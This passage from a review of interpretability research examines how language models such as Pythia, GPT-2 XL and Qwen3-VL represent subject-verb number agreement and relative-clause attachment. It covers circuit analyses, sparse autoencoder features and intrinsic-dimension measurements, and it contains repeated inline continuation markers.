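This is the most direct evidence so far that a model uses one representation of the subject's number in different constructions. Within the attention head, nearly all of the effect runs through a single direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Changing the other 255 dimensions hardly affected the verb. The circuit failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb to the templates, even though the adverb doesn't change the grammatical rule. Some agreement information also passes through another head that they left out, so the model may handle the sentences with adverbs by a different route.

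The circuit kept changing long after the model had learned agreement, though agreement scores would have shown almost none of this. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b chose both verbs of a pair correctly 99 per cent of the time, and at the end of training it did so 94.8 per cent of the time. Early in training, two attention heads in the last layer carried the grammatical number. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. Ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, also learned agreement early and later changed their leading heads. In most runs, fewer neurons at the subject accounted for the effect as training went on.

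### Plural as the marked number

The ten neurons at the subject in Yao's circuit are highly active for plural nouns. For singular nouns, they are no more active than for words that aren't nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result by another method. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state vector as a short list of active features drawn from a much larger set. If h is the state, the encoder computes

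z = TopK(W h + b)

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds h from z. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible, and the hope is that each feature will correspond to something a person can interpret.

In Pythia-70m, a very small transformer, Solinsky and Pakhomov found features for "plural noun", "plural subject" and "produce a plural verb". Removing them from a plural subject such as "men" in "the men in the park" made the model produce "is" instead of "are", and adding them to a singular subject had the opposite effect. The corresponding singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plural and treats singular as the absence of a mark, and they found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. By contrast, the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied has a separate unit for singular subjects.

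Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that some features on plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so a probe could detect information there that the model does not use for agreement.

### New nouns learned from images

If number is an abstract feature in these models, a new noun should be able to acquire it without appearing beside "is", "are" or "these". Studdiford and Misra also examined the vectors of the new nouns that their models learned from pictures. They averaged the vectors of 500 familiar singular nouns, did the same for the plurals, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for number. The new nouns' vectors started at random positions that favoured neither number. During training, the vector for the word shown with one creature moved towards the singular nouns, and the vector for the word shown with several moved towards the plurals.

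The researchers had frozen the rest of each model, so it couldn't develop a new way of handling agreement. Before training the new words, they used four methods to locate the components responsible for agreement. They then intervened on the same components in sentences with the new words. The effects were similar to those for familiar nouns, and the interventions worked equally well for nouns learned from pictures and from text. The mechanism therefore depends on a noun's number and not only on which words the noun has occurred with. The models were less accurate on the new nouns than on familiar ones, and accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose from none to three.

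### Verbs that change attachment for people

Some verbs lead people to expect an explanation involving the object. In "Sally feared Mary because she was so terrifying", "she" refers to Mary. This property, called implicit causality, also influences attachment. In 2011, Hannah Rohde, Roger Levy and Andrew Kehler asked people to complete sentences such as "John detests the children of the musician who". People wrote about the children more often than after "John babysits the children of the musician who", probably because a clause about the children can explain why John detests them. In a reading experiment, people also read a relative-clause verb faster after verbs like "detests" when it agreed with the higher noun ("children" in this example).

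Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, tested 25 LSTMs and two transformers on these sentences. TransformerXL was trained on the same text as the LSTMs, about 100 million words, while GPT-2 XL was trained on far more. The table shows how often each type of model gave lower surprisal to the verb that agreed with the higher noun.

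| Model | After verbs like "detests" (%) | After verbs like "babysits" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 0 | 0 |
| TransformerXL | 25 | 27 |
| GPT-2 XL | 23 | 9 |

All the models strongly preferred low attachment, and verb type had no statistically significant effect on surprisal in any of them. GPT-2 XL's percentages did differ between verb types in the same direction as people's. Davis and van Schijndel built these sentences from only 12 pairs, so they could have missed a weak effect.

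They then measured the correlation between the model's vector for "who" and its vectors for the two nouns. In both transformers, a verb like "detests" made "who" more similar to the higher noun in some layers, but this effect disappeared by the final layers. The LSTMs showed no such effect in any layer. The contrast between verbs did affect GPT-2 XL's pronoun predictions. In contexts like "the man accused the woman because", verbs of this kind lowered the surprisal of a pronoun referring to the object. The information was therefore present and could affect the output, but it did not measurably affect attachment.

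Davis and van Schijndel suggest that the models may never have learned attachment as a syntactic operation. They point to the vectors for "was" and "were". In earlier layers, these were more similar to the noun that agreed with the verb. In the final layers, TransformerXL's vector was closer to the lower noun regardless of agreement, and GPT-2 XL's was no closer to one noun than the other. But by the time a model processes "was", it has already predicted that word, and its final layers are preparing to predict the next one. The link between "was" and its noun is of little use for that prediction, so losing it is weak evidence that the model can't attach clauses.

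The result at "who" matters more because the next word is the verb. But the evidence is still a correlation between vectors, not the result of an intervention. "The children" might become more similar to "who" just because "detests" makes the children the likely topic of what follows, even if the model has not linked the relative clause to them.

### Representations of ambiguous attachment

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, compared sentences such as "the friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", where either person could have given birth, with "the boy of the mother who gave birth got cold", where only the mother could. In six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors for a set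 of sentences vary. They estimated this by comparing each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, because the two distances are almost equal in a space of many dimensions.

The ambiguous sentences generally had a slightly higher intrinsic dimension, and the difference was not confined to particular layers. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the models may keep both readings open until the end of the sentence. The difference could also arise because the two sentences in each pair have different nouns, or because the ambiguous ones were harder for the models to predict.

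The researchers also skipped one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. Skipping layers affected ambiguous and unambiguous sentences alike. This doesn't rule out a structure that the models use for attachment, because skipping a whole layer also disrupts much else, and the researchers didn't measure which noun the models favoured.

### Which requirements the internal evidence meets

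Judged by the four requirements for an abstract representation, the internal evidence for agreement is much stronger than that for attachment.

| Requirement | Agreement | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for new words | met in two models that accept images | no internal test |
| Follows structure over word order | largely met, but nearby nouns interfere | not shown |
| Serves different constructions | met in Pythia-1b, partly in other models | weak evidence from priming |
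| Affects predictions | met, through interventions | not shown |

No single model has passed all four tests for agreement. The images experiment used Qwen3-VL, the circuit for relative clauses comes from Pythia-1b, and the clearest account of a unit that follows sentence structure comes from an LSTM. The combined evidence is still strong, because different research groups changed the model's internal representation of the subject's number in different ways, and the verb changed with it. The evidence is weakest on the test of whether models follow structure over word order. The LSTM had a unit that tracked the subject, but other units followed the last noun. The Pythia circuit failed when an adverb was added, which suggests that it depends partly on position.

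Researchers have found information in transformers that could guide the choice of attachment, but they have not identified a state that represents the choice itself. To look for one using Yao's method of exchanging activations, a researcher could take two contexts that lead a large model to favour different nouns, exchange its activations at "who", and measure whether the preference between "was" and "were" changes. The two contexts would have to differ only in an earlier sentence, so that the exchange did not also change the number of either noun. If the exchange also changed the model's answer to a question about which person the clause described, the model would have a representation of attachment that it used for more than choosing a verb.
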